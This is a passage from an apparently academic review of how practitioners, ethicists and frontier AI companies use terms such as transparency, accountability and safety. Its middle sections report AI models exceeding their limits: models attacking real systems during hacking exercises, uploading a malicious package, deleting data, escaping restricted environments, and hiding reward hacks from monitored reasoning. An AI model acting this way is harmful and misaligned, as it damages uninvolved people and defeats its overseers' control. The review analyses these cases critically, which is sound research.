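Leadership commitment, stated principles and generative AI policies were each associated with all eight practices. The odds ratios for leadership commitment ranged from 1.94 to 4.42, and the lowest for stated principles was 1.83, for privacy. Clear incentives were associated with every practice except privacy and transparency. Smith and colleagues take this to mean that individuals can do some things without a reward, while audits and tests need the organisation's support.

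These findings do not show that principles or policies caused the practices. The analysis adjusted for company size and industry, but each respondent reported both the conditions at work and their own actions. Someone may learn that the company has principles by taking its responsible AI training. A company that already does adversarial testing may write a policy to formalise it. Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may introduce such measures together as part of one strategy, but say that their data cannot confirm this. A company that only published a list of principles would have no reason to expect the same results.

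### Ethics staff who have to bargain

Some companies employ people specifically to work on AI ethics. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but they lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time for a fairness test and often the money to relabel a dataset, so ethics staff had to persuade them to approve the work. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious objection would delay the launch. Consultations went better when they happened early enough to change the design.

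One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." This approach gives everyone a shared goal, but it works less well when a fault affects few paying customers. If a fault affects people who stammer, and they make up a tiny part of the market, a team that cares only about average quality might reasonably fix something else.

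Company targets also shaped what ethics staff could argue. When one staff member recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The designers of the fairness checklist had deliberately left out that kind of number. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing users down, but never saw evidence that strong. The team also had three managers during the three-month internship, which made it hard to learn what earlier staff had tried.

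People who pressed an objection took a personal risk. One interviewee left a company after realising that if a problem appeared near a launch, he would have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Interviewees said people from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more strongly.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports many of the same obstacles from interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven of them did responsible AI work in their own time, outside their official jobs. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, lacked suitable measures of success and left it unclear whose job the work was. Some staff got attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem, and one circulated screenshots of a system's bad outputs. Internal training and support from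 legal teams also helped.

A workshop later held by Rakova and colleagues recommended, among other things, giving people at several levels the power to veto a product. A veto would change the bargaining, because the product team would have to answer the objection before launching. Using it would still carry a personal risk, since the person's promotion might depend on a manager who missed targets because of the veto. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists a lack of power to act as one of four common barriers to this work, and argues that technical approaches alone do not address the full range.

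### Formal roles and the fear of box-ticking

Companies have made this work more formal since 2023, according to the review by Deng and colleagues. Recent studies describe engineers, designers and policy analysts whose official job is responsible AI. Some companies have set up steering committees or oversight boards with members from several departments. Others have made checklists and internal audits mandatory, or apply responsible AI criteria to the systems they buy as well as those they build. Teams are also increasingly keeping databases of failures that users report.

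It is harder to know how widespread these arrangements are. The review mostly compares studies of different people, and researchers can now recruit specialists whose jobs hardly existed in 2019. These specialists are more likely to describe a formal process than engineers at companies without one. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from throughout the period, report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. Responsible AI teams remain understaffed, and many practitioners take on work beyond their formal roles, which leads to burnout.

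Deng and colleagues describe practitioners at small companies who saw the value of checking for bias and explaining their models but had little time or money to do so. A ten-person company also cannot easily have a review board independent of the people whose work it reviews. Small companies can still share the work. Smith and colleagues cite research on German start-ups that succeeded by treating ethics as both an individual and a collective responsibility, which suited the country's tradition of group decision-making in companies.

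Practitioners in several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed worried that formal processes were turning into box-ticking because teams lacked the time to do them properly. People might complete documentation for the compliance department and evaluate fairness for show. One of the practitioners who adapted the fairness checklist shared this concern, and wanted the checklist to help data scientists start conversations with decision-makers rather than create "busywork".

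The timing of an impact assessment can determine whether a team is able to fix the problems it finds. If the dictation team completes the assessment while planning the product, it can still set aside money to record people who stammer. If the product manager fills it in the week before launch, the team may have to either delay the release or write that the lack of these recordings is acceptable.

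## What do these terms mean inside the frontier AI companies?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. Deng and colleagues, whose search ended in August 2025, call for research inside these companies. No study since then seems to have asked the companies' staff what they mean by ethical terms. The closest is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), whose interviewees included seven research scientists at frontier companies and four who had left one. The interviewers asked about automating AI research and decisions to deploy models, not fairness or accountability.

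An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) is closer to the subject, but it studied the AI safety community rather than the companies. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found a close-knit network that has its own jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation.

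The remaining evidence is what the companies publish and what their employees tell journalists. A published safety framework shows what a company will commit to in public, but an engineer there may never have read it. An employee who speaks to a reporter may care about the subject more than most colleagues.

### Safety and ethics as rival vocabularies

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. In the table, "alignment" usually means getting a model to act as people intend.

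| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word. The one that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, who had been Uber's "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer". OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word in the text.

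The figures for "ethics" may be slightly too low. They add up to 16 over the whole period, which is also the number of articles, even though five of those articles used the word more than once. The gap between "ethics" and "safety" is far too wide for this to matter. Changes of meaning are a bigger problem for word counts. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in the technical sense of the rule a system uses to choose its next action. By 2023 OpenAI was increasingly using it for rules that govern people and companies.

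OpenAI also wrote differently for different readers. About 17% of its 180 research publications used "ethics" or a related word, compared with 4% of the web articles. OpenAI and outside partners co-wrote two of the three publications that used the word most. The website is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's researchers talk to one another.

Word counts alone cannot establish Wilfley and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics washing. A team could test a model for racial bias and call the work "safety", just as managers often act for moral reasons without using moral language. On OpenAI's website, "safety" also covers security, governance and public engagement, so not all of its 687 appearances in 2024 concern catastrophes.

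Wording matters more when it decides which risks get a threshold and a formal assessment. In a submission to the OECD's reporting framework, Google lists "transparency and accountability risks", such as unclear provenance or a lack of explainability, in a general map of risks. It has a separate Frontier Safety Framework for severe risks, built around capability levels it considers critical. The frontier safety chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A lack of explainability might contribute to any of these, but the chapter has no heading for it.

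Suppose a city uses a frontier model to advise people claiming housing benefit. Two conscientious reviewers could both ask whether the model is transparent, predictable and accountable, but check almost entirely different things.

| Term | A reviewer concerned with catastrophic risk | A reviewer concerned with fairness and rights |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Has the developer disclosed whether the model could help someone make a weapon? | Can a claimant find out why the chatbot said they were ineligible? |
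| Predictability | Could the model ignore its limits in a situation nobody has tested? | Do claimants who write in broken English get equally good advice? |
| Accountability | Who can stop the developer from releasing the model? | Who will hear a claimant's appeal? |

The first reviewer raises harms that could affect people who have never heard of the chatbot, while the second raises harms that are individually smaller but may already be happening, mostly to people with little power. The city needs both reviewers because a model that cannot help anyone make a weapon may still generate an answer denying a family's claim to a home.

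Researchers in the two fields also collect different evidence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares 4,226 papers on AI ethics with 2,182 on AI safety. Automated metrics appear in 94% of the safety papers and 69% of the ethics papers, and only about 1% of the safety papers study people. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers concern how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Catastrophic risks are almost absent from these papers, although they feature heavily in the public case for safety research. The comparison covers peer-reviewed work, so it misses much of what frontier companies publish on their own websites.

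### What companies disclose, and to whom

Frontier companies' main public documents are safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle severe risks, and model reports, which describe the tests it ran on a particular model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on several criteria, including risk culture, where eight companies scored 10% or less. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for committing to build awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, ask them about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50%, for mandatory training in information security. These scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company might do more than its framework describes.

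Model reports have become longer, but not necessarily more informative. In April 2025, weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published a report on the model that an AI governance expert called "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The Gemini 4 Argon report runs to more than 90 pages and includes sections on testing by outside organisations, which readers can use to check the company's own account. But few benefit claimants, or council staff choosing a chatbot, could judge such a long technical document.

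The law now requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice send their full model reports to that office, so the regulator may learn much more than the public does.

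The two laws also define the risks differently. California's act covers catastrophic risk, defined partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights. A model that gave thousands of claimants worse advice because of their ethnicity would fall well outside the Californian definition, but might meet the European one if the effects were large enough.

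Inside the companies, transparency has also come to mean that developers can read a model's reasoning, a sense of the word that hardly existed in 2019. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. The written reasoning resembles an explanation, but the model produces it the same way it produces all its other text, and it may leave out what actually led to the answer.

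Training can make the problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report about a small Google training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of "reward hacks" (ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

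Developers are the main audience for this kind of transparency, as they were for most of the explanation tools that Bhatt and colleagues studied. Someone claiming housing benefit might gain indirectly if developers caught a model inventing the rules. But even if developers could read the model's reasoning, the claimant could still have no explanation of the decision.

### Does behaviour in tests hold in real use?

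The makers of the coffee machine that fails twice in ten attempts used "predictability" to mean doing the same thing each time in the same situation. Frontier companies have a further problem, because they cannot list the situations in which their models will be used. They have to infer how a model will behave in real use from its behavior in tests, and it may behave differently in the two.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing a hacking exercise with a fictional target and hidden data to retrieve. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed.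 Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked passwords or keys that the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as it investigated. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' own conduct. By September, the company thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

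The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had called off its attack once it realised that the target was real. When the researchers reran that case, the model carried on most of the time, so the original run alone would have given too favourable an impression of it.

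Anthropic's checks before release had not shown a risk of misconduct this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since added one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result does not establish how they would behave on the real internet.

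A model's behaviour in one kind of test may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out of its restricted environment in software and data tasks, yet it took harmful actions in nearly a third of the hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to break out in about 60% of the software and data tasks. The Mythos 5 result fits poorly with Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything, although the company's released products have safeguards that these tests lacked.

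The UK government's AI Security Institute saw similar conduct when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access it had deliberately provided. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

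An engineer could suggest disconnecting the test computers, much as the consultancy in the five-company study ran its system only in confined spaces. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents it described in September, but argues that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. The products themselves can't rely on isolation alone, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

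The September case involving Claude Opus 4.7 also shows how the safety vocabulary can draw attention away from other concerns. The model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic assesses this as recklessness, which is useful for anyone trying to train a better model. A privacy officer would see a breach of data belonging to people who may never have used Claude.

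### Who can stop a release?

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first.

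These employees seem to feel more responsible for what their companies build than did the engineers who expected a client or the next engineer to deal with any harm. The comparison is loose because Mills's sources are anonymous. The dispute is also not simply between staff and management. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead publicly quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

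OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a recent model whose training the company had delayed to improve security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The September incidents support this, since at least one of the models involved was an internal research model.

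Keeping a model internal could also make the company less accountable for it, because developers usually publish a model report only when they release a model. California's act partly covers this gap by requiring the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not automatically see those summaries.

Anthropic has added its own check at this stage, a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before staff can use it more widely as an agent, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. By requiring this review, Anthropic treats internal use as a decision that somebody has to justify. However, 24 hours is not long, given that a single run in the September incidents could involve up to 34 hours of work.

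A worried employee also needs the power to act. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from past disasters, describes a safety culture as one in which a junior pilot can legitimately override a senior one when safety requires it. Organisations with such a culture share responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. The paper also warns that a company can't install a culture like an operating system. At a frontier company, a safety culture would mean that any researcher could halt a release for review without risking their career, and that everyone knew who would decide whether to resume it.

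Outside investigators can question a company in ways that its own staff cannot. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, which evaluates AI models, investigate the September incidents. The agreement gives METR access to a wide range of records and to employees, who may share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, and any extension needs Anthropic's consent, although the company says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Deng and colleagues caution that evaluations a company commissions are not truly independent, because the company chooses to have them and controls the terms.

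METR can therefore act as part of Bovens's forum, by asking questions and passing judgment, but it cannot make Anthropic withdraw a model. The organisations whose systems Claude entered had not agreed to take part in a test, and they have even less say over such decisions. Anthropic says it has notified all of them, which gives them information and perhaps grounds for a complaint.

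## Do practitioners and ethicists disagree about meaning or about application?

Suppose a developer at a lender logs every change to a credit model and calls the model transparent. An ethicist objects that rejected applicants never learn why the lender turned them down. The developer may mean something else by "transparent". Or the two may agree that people should be able to understand a system, but disagree about which people and how much. Or the developer may agree with the ethicist completely but have no time or permission to write explanations for applicants.

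The remedy depends on why practitioners and ethicists differ. If they use the same word for different things, a glossary would help. If they disagree about what a principle requires of a lender, for example, they need arguments and probably some evidence about applicants. If a developer agrees with the ethicists but cannot act, the developer needs time or authority, and an ethics course would help little.

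Much of the literature calls both kinds of disagreement a "principles-to-practices gap". *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) offers five explanations for the gap, including a divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools. Of these two, only the divide between disciplines could easily produce differences of meaning.

### When two people share a concept

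In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it. The concept is what people with very different politics can agree on: institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. A libertarian and a socialist hold rival conceptions, and their disagreement is genuine because they are answering the same question.

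Hayes and colleagues define transparency as an audience being able to get enough information for its purpose. That definition can serve as a concept in this sense, and a conception then specifies the audience and the purpose. The developer and the ethicist could hold rival conceptions, with engineers as the developer's audience and applicants as the ethicist's.

Practitioners and ethicists sometimes use the same word for different concepts, in which case they aren't disagreeing. In computing, a process can be called "transparent to the user" because nobody notices it, which has little to do with informing anyone. According to an article published by AIhub, Kant used "autonomy" for the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, while engineers use it for a machine that works without real-time human direction.

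Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described concepts, including art and democracy, whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". His example is an imaginary game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin. Each team's supporters call their own team "the champions", meaning the side that plays best, and try to win over others. They may all admit that one team has the most supporters without conceding that it plays best.

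Gallie thought an essentially contested concept must be used to praise some achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can reasonably rank differently, and new circumstances must be able to change what counts as achieving it. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word, and have some appreciation of the others' criteria.

Gallie anticipated the objection that the teams might be playing different games and confusing themselves by using one word for them. He replied that they are playing the same game if they all developed their styles by imitating a common exemplar, such as an earlier team that everyone accepts as showing how to play. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, gives a real case from medicine. Two camps disagree about what professionalism requires of doctors, but both claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor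 and differ only in how they weight the components of professionalism.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counts fairness and dignity among these contested concepts. Fairness fits Gallie's description well. Transparency fits less well, since Turilli and Floridi argue that disclosure can be ethically neutral, in which case calling something transparent need not be praise. The interviews also show little sign that developers know ethicists dispute their use of "transparency" or "accountability", and developers who have never come across the ethicists' sense of a word are not defending their own sense against it.

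Karklina (2022), writing about human dignity in international law, warns that people are tempted to call a concept essentially contested because doing so relieves them of the pressure to define it. A company can accept that philosophers will never agree about fairness and still write down what it will check before launching a product.

### Specifying a norm

Most disagreements at work are about how to apply a general norm in a particular case, which is a narrower question than what a word means. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson suggested that people could get from a norm to a decision by making the norm more specific, adding clauses about who must do what, when, how and for whom, until it is clear what to do. This was an alternative to the two methods people usually assume they must use, which are deducing the answer from the norm and weighing competing norms by intuition. Roughly,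 any action that satisfies the specified norm must also satisfy the original, and the added clauses must be relevant to the original. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) discusses the method as a way to keep a stable connection between an ethical theory and its use in particular cases.

A lender could specify the norm "be transparent to the people your decisions affect" as "tell each rejected applicant, in plain language and within a week, which factors counted most against them". A lender that does this has also been transparent to those applicants. "Log every change to the model" specifies a different norm, about being able to trace how the system was built. The lender could log every change and still tell applicants nothing, though the log may help it write its explanations.

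This test only works if people agree on the norm they start from. Dignum defines transparency as requiring algorithms that people can inspect, but does not say which people. A team that lets only its own engineers inspect the model could therefore claim to have specified Dignum's norm, and the ethicist would have to argue that applicants should be able to inspect it too.

A specification can also pass the test without being the right one. If one lender gave applicants two reasons and another gave six, both would pass. Mittelstadt argues that agreement on a general principle does not carry over to the rules people derive from it, so each step needs its own justification. A lender therefore can't show that two reasons are enough by citing the 73 documents that endorse transparency in the survey by Jobin and colleagues.

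### What evidence would tell them apart

The three explanations predict different reactions from the developer.

| What happens | If the developer has a different concept | If the developer specifies the same concept differently | If the developer agrees but cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ethicist explains their definition | "That isn't what I meant by the word" | "That asks too much", or "applicants wouldn't use it" | "Yes, and we fall short" |
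| They agree to use two different words | The disagreement disappears | The disagreement continues | Nothing changes |
| The developer gets more time and authority | Nothing changes | Little changes | Applicants start getting explanations |

Researchers have rarely tried all three with the same people. Most interviewers ask what a team does, and any of these developers might answer "we log our changes." The existing studies still offer some clues, because interviewees often explain their reasons.

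### Transparency: mostly a dispute about the audience

The technology officer told Vakkuri and colleagues that paper-plant operators did not need to know what happened inside the system. This reasoning is based on the premise that transparency should meet people's needs, which the ethicist also accepts. They disagree about what operators need, which is partly a question of fact. If a trial showed that operators caught more bad suggestions when the screen showed which sensor each one came from, the officer would have grounds to change the policy without changing what "transparent" means. If the operators ignored the explanations, the ethicist would have reason to reconsider what operators need.

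Other practitioners already agree with the ethicist. The organisation that wanted to tell drivers which past customers had influenced their insurance price had the right audience in mind but could not make the method work.

There is less evidence that developers have a different concept of transparency, and some of it may result from how researchers classified their answers. Vakkuri and colleagues asked about documentation and classified the answers as being about transparency themselves. Their interviewees may never have thought of a change log as a kind of transparency, in which case they had no unusual concept of transparency.

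The member of a news organisation's product team who feared that explanations would provoke complaints fits none of the three, because people can share a concept, agree on what it requires and be able to act on it, but still prefer not to.

### Accountability: a deeper difference

Practitioners are familiar with having to answer to somebody, and they mention courts, regulators, lost customers and, at CSIRO, other scientists. Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain itself to a forum that can impose consequences, covers all of these. "Answer to anyone who can sue us" would be a legitimate specification of Bovens's norm, but it would not satisfy Cooper and colleagues, who think the people harmed nearly always belong in the forum. Whether practitioners have narrowed the principle or replaced it depends on which academic definition the critic uses.

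Some practitioners leave out the forum. The "chain of custody" at the multinational technology company recorded who was responsible for each stage, but not whom they had to answer to. This is closer to a different concept than to a different application of the same one, since a company could keep perfect records of ownership and never explain itself to anyone outside.

Two people who work on AI against human trafficking show how the forum can become inaccessible to those affected. A software engineer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethical questions belong to the "applicator" of a technology, because its creator cannot know how others will use it. The investigator who worked with dark web data said that, after several layers of validation, it was "up to the courts to decide". A court is a real forum and can throw out bad evidence, but it would probably never hear from people whose data the tools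 had collected if no prosecution followed.

A third interviewee, who had worked for charities before becoming a developer, complained that people in the field "just speak words like accountability" without explaining what they mean. The interviewee compared this to how they use the word "technology" to win funding. If the complaint is fair, some speakers have no particular concept in mind and use the word for its effect.

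Ruster lists four common barriers to responsible AI practice: a lack of power to act, the belief that technology is neutral, an organisation's culture, and the habit of thinking about software as modules in a supply chain. The list suggests that several explanations can be true in one company. Engineers who think their tool is neutral may not see that they have anything to answer for, while those who think in modules may accept that they are accountable, but only for their own part. Giving either group the power to veto launches would not change much by itself.

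### What doctors have and developers lack

Mittelstadt doubts that principles would guide AI developers as well as they guide doctors, even if everyone agreed on what the words meant. The comparison is natural because AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Beauchamp, who developed the medical principles with James Childress in the 1970s, describes them as "relatively general norms of conduct" and as a starting point. According to Mittelstadt, doctors have four kinds of help in turning these principles into decisions, and AI developers lack all of them.

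Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, even when they disagree about what that involves. Professional codes and the law reinforce this common aim with fiduciary duties, which require doctors to put their patients' interests first. A developer at a lender has no such duty to loan applicants and works for a company whose interests may conflict with theirs. Mittelstadt argues that this makes ethical decision-making competitive rather than cooperative.

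Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, required doctors to do patients good but included little about patients' own wishes. Respect for autonomy grew later, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the American Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. A doctor who reads "respect autonomy" can draw on this history. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their choices affected people.

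The third kind of help is a set of tested methods. Clinicians seldom reason directly from principles, relying instead on hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases, which already incorporate the principles. Methods for bringing values into software design exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, and it is hard to use them to check whether a finished product reflects the values people discussed.

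Finally, medicine has ways to enforce its standards. A negligent doctor can lose their licence to practise, and a patient can sue. A developer expelled by the IEEE can usually keep working, because most countries do not require software engineers to have a licence.

Mittelstadt's points are relevant to more than one of the explanations. Two conscientious teams without shared history and methods will probably specify fairness differently, and a team that knows what fairness requires may still not do it if common aims and enforcement are missing. Enforcement may matter most. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced the code and built it into their culture.

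The comparison slightly overstates how well medical ethics works, as Mittelstadt partly admits. Hospitals also have budgets, and centuries of ethical codes have not prevented negligence. The comparison is also dated, because the EU and California have since passed laws that bind AI companies, though these laws do not create a profession whose members can lose the right to practise. Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations, because employers always constrain what developers can do.

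### Are the principles useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes much further, calling AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn considers them meaningless because almost anyone can endorse them. The oil and gas industry, for example, promotes its own use of AI as sustainable, and a company can define a word like "justice" to suit a product it has already decided to build. The principles are isolated because engineers study and work in places that largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to companies that break them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects against its principles, but gave the council no power to veto any project. Munn also thinks principles do harm by diverting money and expertise from better work.

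Some of Munn's evidence is weaker than it looks. Munn cites interviewees who told Vakkuri and colleagues that their companies' AI development took no account of ethics, but does not mention the practical measures the same people described.

Defenders of guidelines accept that no one can work out what to do from a list of principles alone. They reply that many guidelines now contain much more, including dozens of detailed requirements for each stage of development. Ryan and Stahl's *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* sets out the recommendations on which guidelines converge, to clarify what developers and users are each expected to do.

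Vagueness can also be useful. Because fairness metrics can conflict, a principle that named one metric would be wrong in some settings. A guideline can instead require developers to choose a metric for their setting, justify it and publish the choice. This is a good answer to the charge that vague principles are meaningless, but it gives limited help to a loan applicant who objects to the metric and has no other lender.

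Principles such as accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency can also conflict, for example when courts use algorithms in sentencing. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, discusses what decision-makers should do in such cases and finds advantages and disadvantages in using guidelines for them.

Defenders answer the complaint that principles lack enforcement by pointing out that no document enforces itself. Laws, contracts and auditors have to do the enforcing, and they need a standard to enforce. Munn's own proposals support a similar point. Munn wants companies to work with the communities that AI harms most and to do more unglamorous work, such as auditing systems and documenting datasets. Munn groups the unglamorous work under transparency and accountability, which are among the most common AI ethics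 principles. Munn's objection therefore seems to apply mainly to principles that nobody has specified or enforced, and Mittelstadt would agree with that.

O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, is sceptical for a different reason, remarking that "there are no ethics of differential equations, printing or hammers". But medicine has had its own ethics for centuries, because doctors make decisions about other people's lives. A model used to decide who gets a loan also affects other people's lives, which makes it more like medicine than like a hammer.

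### Studies that reject the picture of a gap

Several recent authors reject the assumption, shared by Munn and Mittelstadt, that principles come first and practice then meets them or falls short. *Responsible AI* (2026) describes the gap between principles and practice as a sign of a conceptual error, in which people treat the relationship between value and responsibility as a trade-off to optimise rather than a tension they have to keep managing. Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise demands for ready-made rules or guidance from hired ethicists because these can turn ethics into another technical task. They prefer lasting arrangements for people, including those with first-hand knowledge of the subject, to reflect together.

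Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to the metaphor of a gap between principles and practices. It suggests that the two are separate, that people move from one to the other in a straight line, and that neither changes. In fieldwork with three start-ups that had AI in their portfolios, the researchers found instead that principles and practices were integrated and developed in no fixed order, and that the values behind them changed with time and circumstances. A start-up might promise to respect its users, then realize when one first asks it to delete their data that it has never decided what respect requires. It could then change both its software and its promise.

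All three start-ups were actively rewriting their principles and practices, and the two are most likely to influence each other in organisations like these. The metaphor may suit a large company better. When a central office writes a policy and a product team receives it as a form, principles and practices are separate, and influence may run mostly one way.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel tried to explain why people who share a moral aim still differ. Most earlier studies looked at technology companies, where the pursuit of profit is an obvious explanation for broken promises. The 14 people Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed between October 2025 and February 2026 were all involved with AI for fighting human trafficking and wanted to stop exploitation. The interviewees still disagreed, as the designer of the chatbot for possible victims and the dark-web investigator did about storing personal data.

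The researchers connect these differences to institutions and professions. They describe four "moral economies", or shared ideas of what counts as good work. These centre on the safety and control of the people at risk, finding hidden exploitation, managing companies' risks, and who has the knowledge and standing to describe trafficking at all. Individuals often drew on more than one. One researcher refused to share case data with the police, and the refusal was legitimate because the researcher's unit was responsible for protecting victims. Someone in an investigative team would have found it much harder to defend.

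The study does not entirely exclude profit motives, because some interviewees worked for companies. One, who led work on software that rates the risk of forced labour in supply chains, said, "we still need to drive revenue first". But commercial pressure cannot explain why a charity and an investigator reached opposite conclusions about storing data.

### The workers' photographs

One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's cases illustrates such a disagreement. A computing researcher was on a team that built a tool to screen workers for possible exploitation. Some workers had similar names, so the frontline staff sensibly wanted the tool to store photographs, since confusing two workers could send help to the wrong person. The team weighed "the value versus the risk of harm" and left the photographs out, judging that they were not in the workers' best interest. The paper does not specify the harm, but an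 exploitative employer who got hold of the photographs could presumably see who had asked for help.

Both sides in this case wanted to protect the workers, and both seem to have understood privacy, but they disagreed about what protection required. The frontline staff wanted to make sure that help reached the right person, while the developers wanted to store nothing that could expose a worker to the wrong person. These aims conflicted over whether to store workers' photographs. A better definition of privacy would not have settled the matter. It would have been more useful to know how often staff confused two workers, who could access the database, and whether something safer, such as a code number, would work as well.

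Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow concerns like this through four stages, and a concern can disappear at any of them.

| Stage | The photographs | Where a similar concern failed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | The team saw a photograph as a danger to the worker as well as a way to identify them | A practitioner in data-driven investigations had almost nothing to say about racial profiling |
| Judging its importance | The team weighed the danger against the staff's reasons | The lead on supply-chain software put revenue before harm to workers |
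| Acting on it | A research institute gave the team the "luxury of time" | An academic with a prototype for shipping had no resources to work with its intended users |
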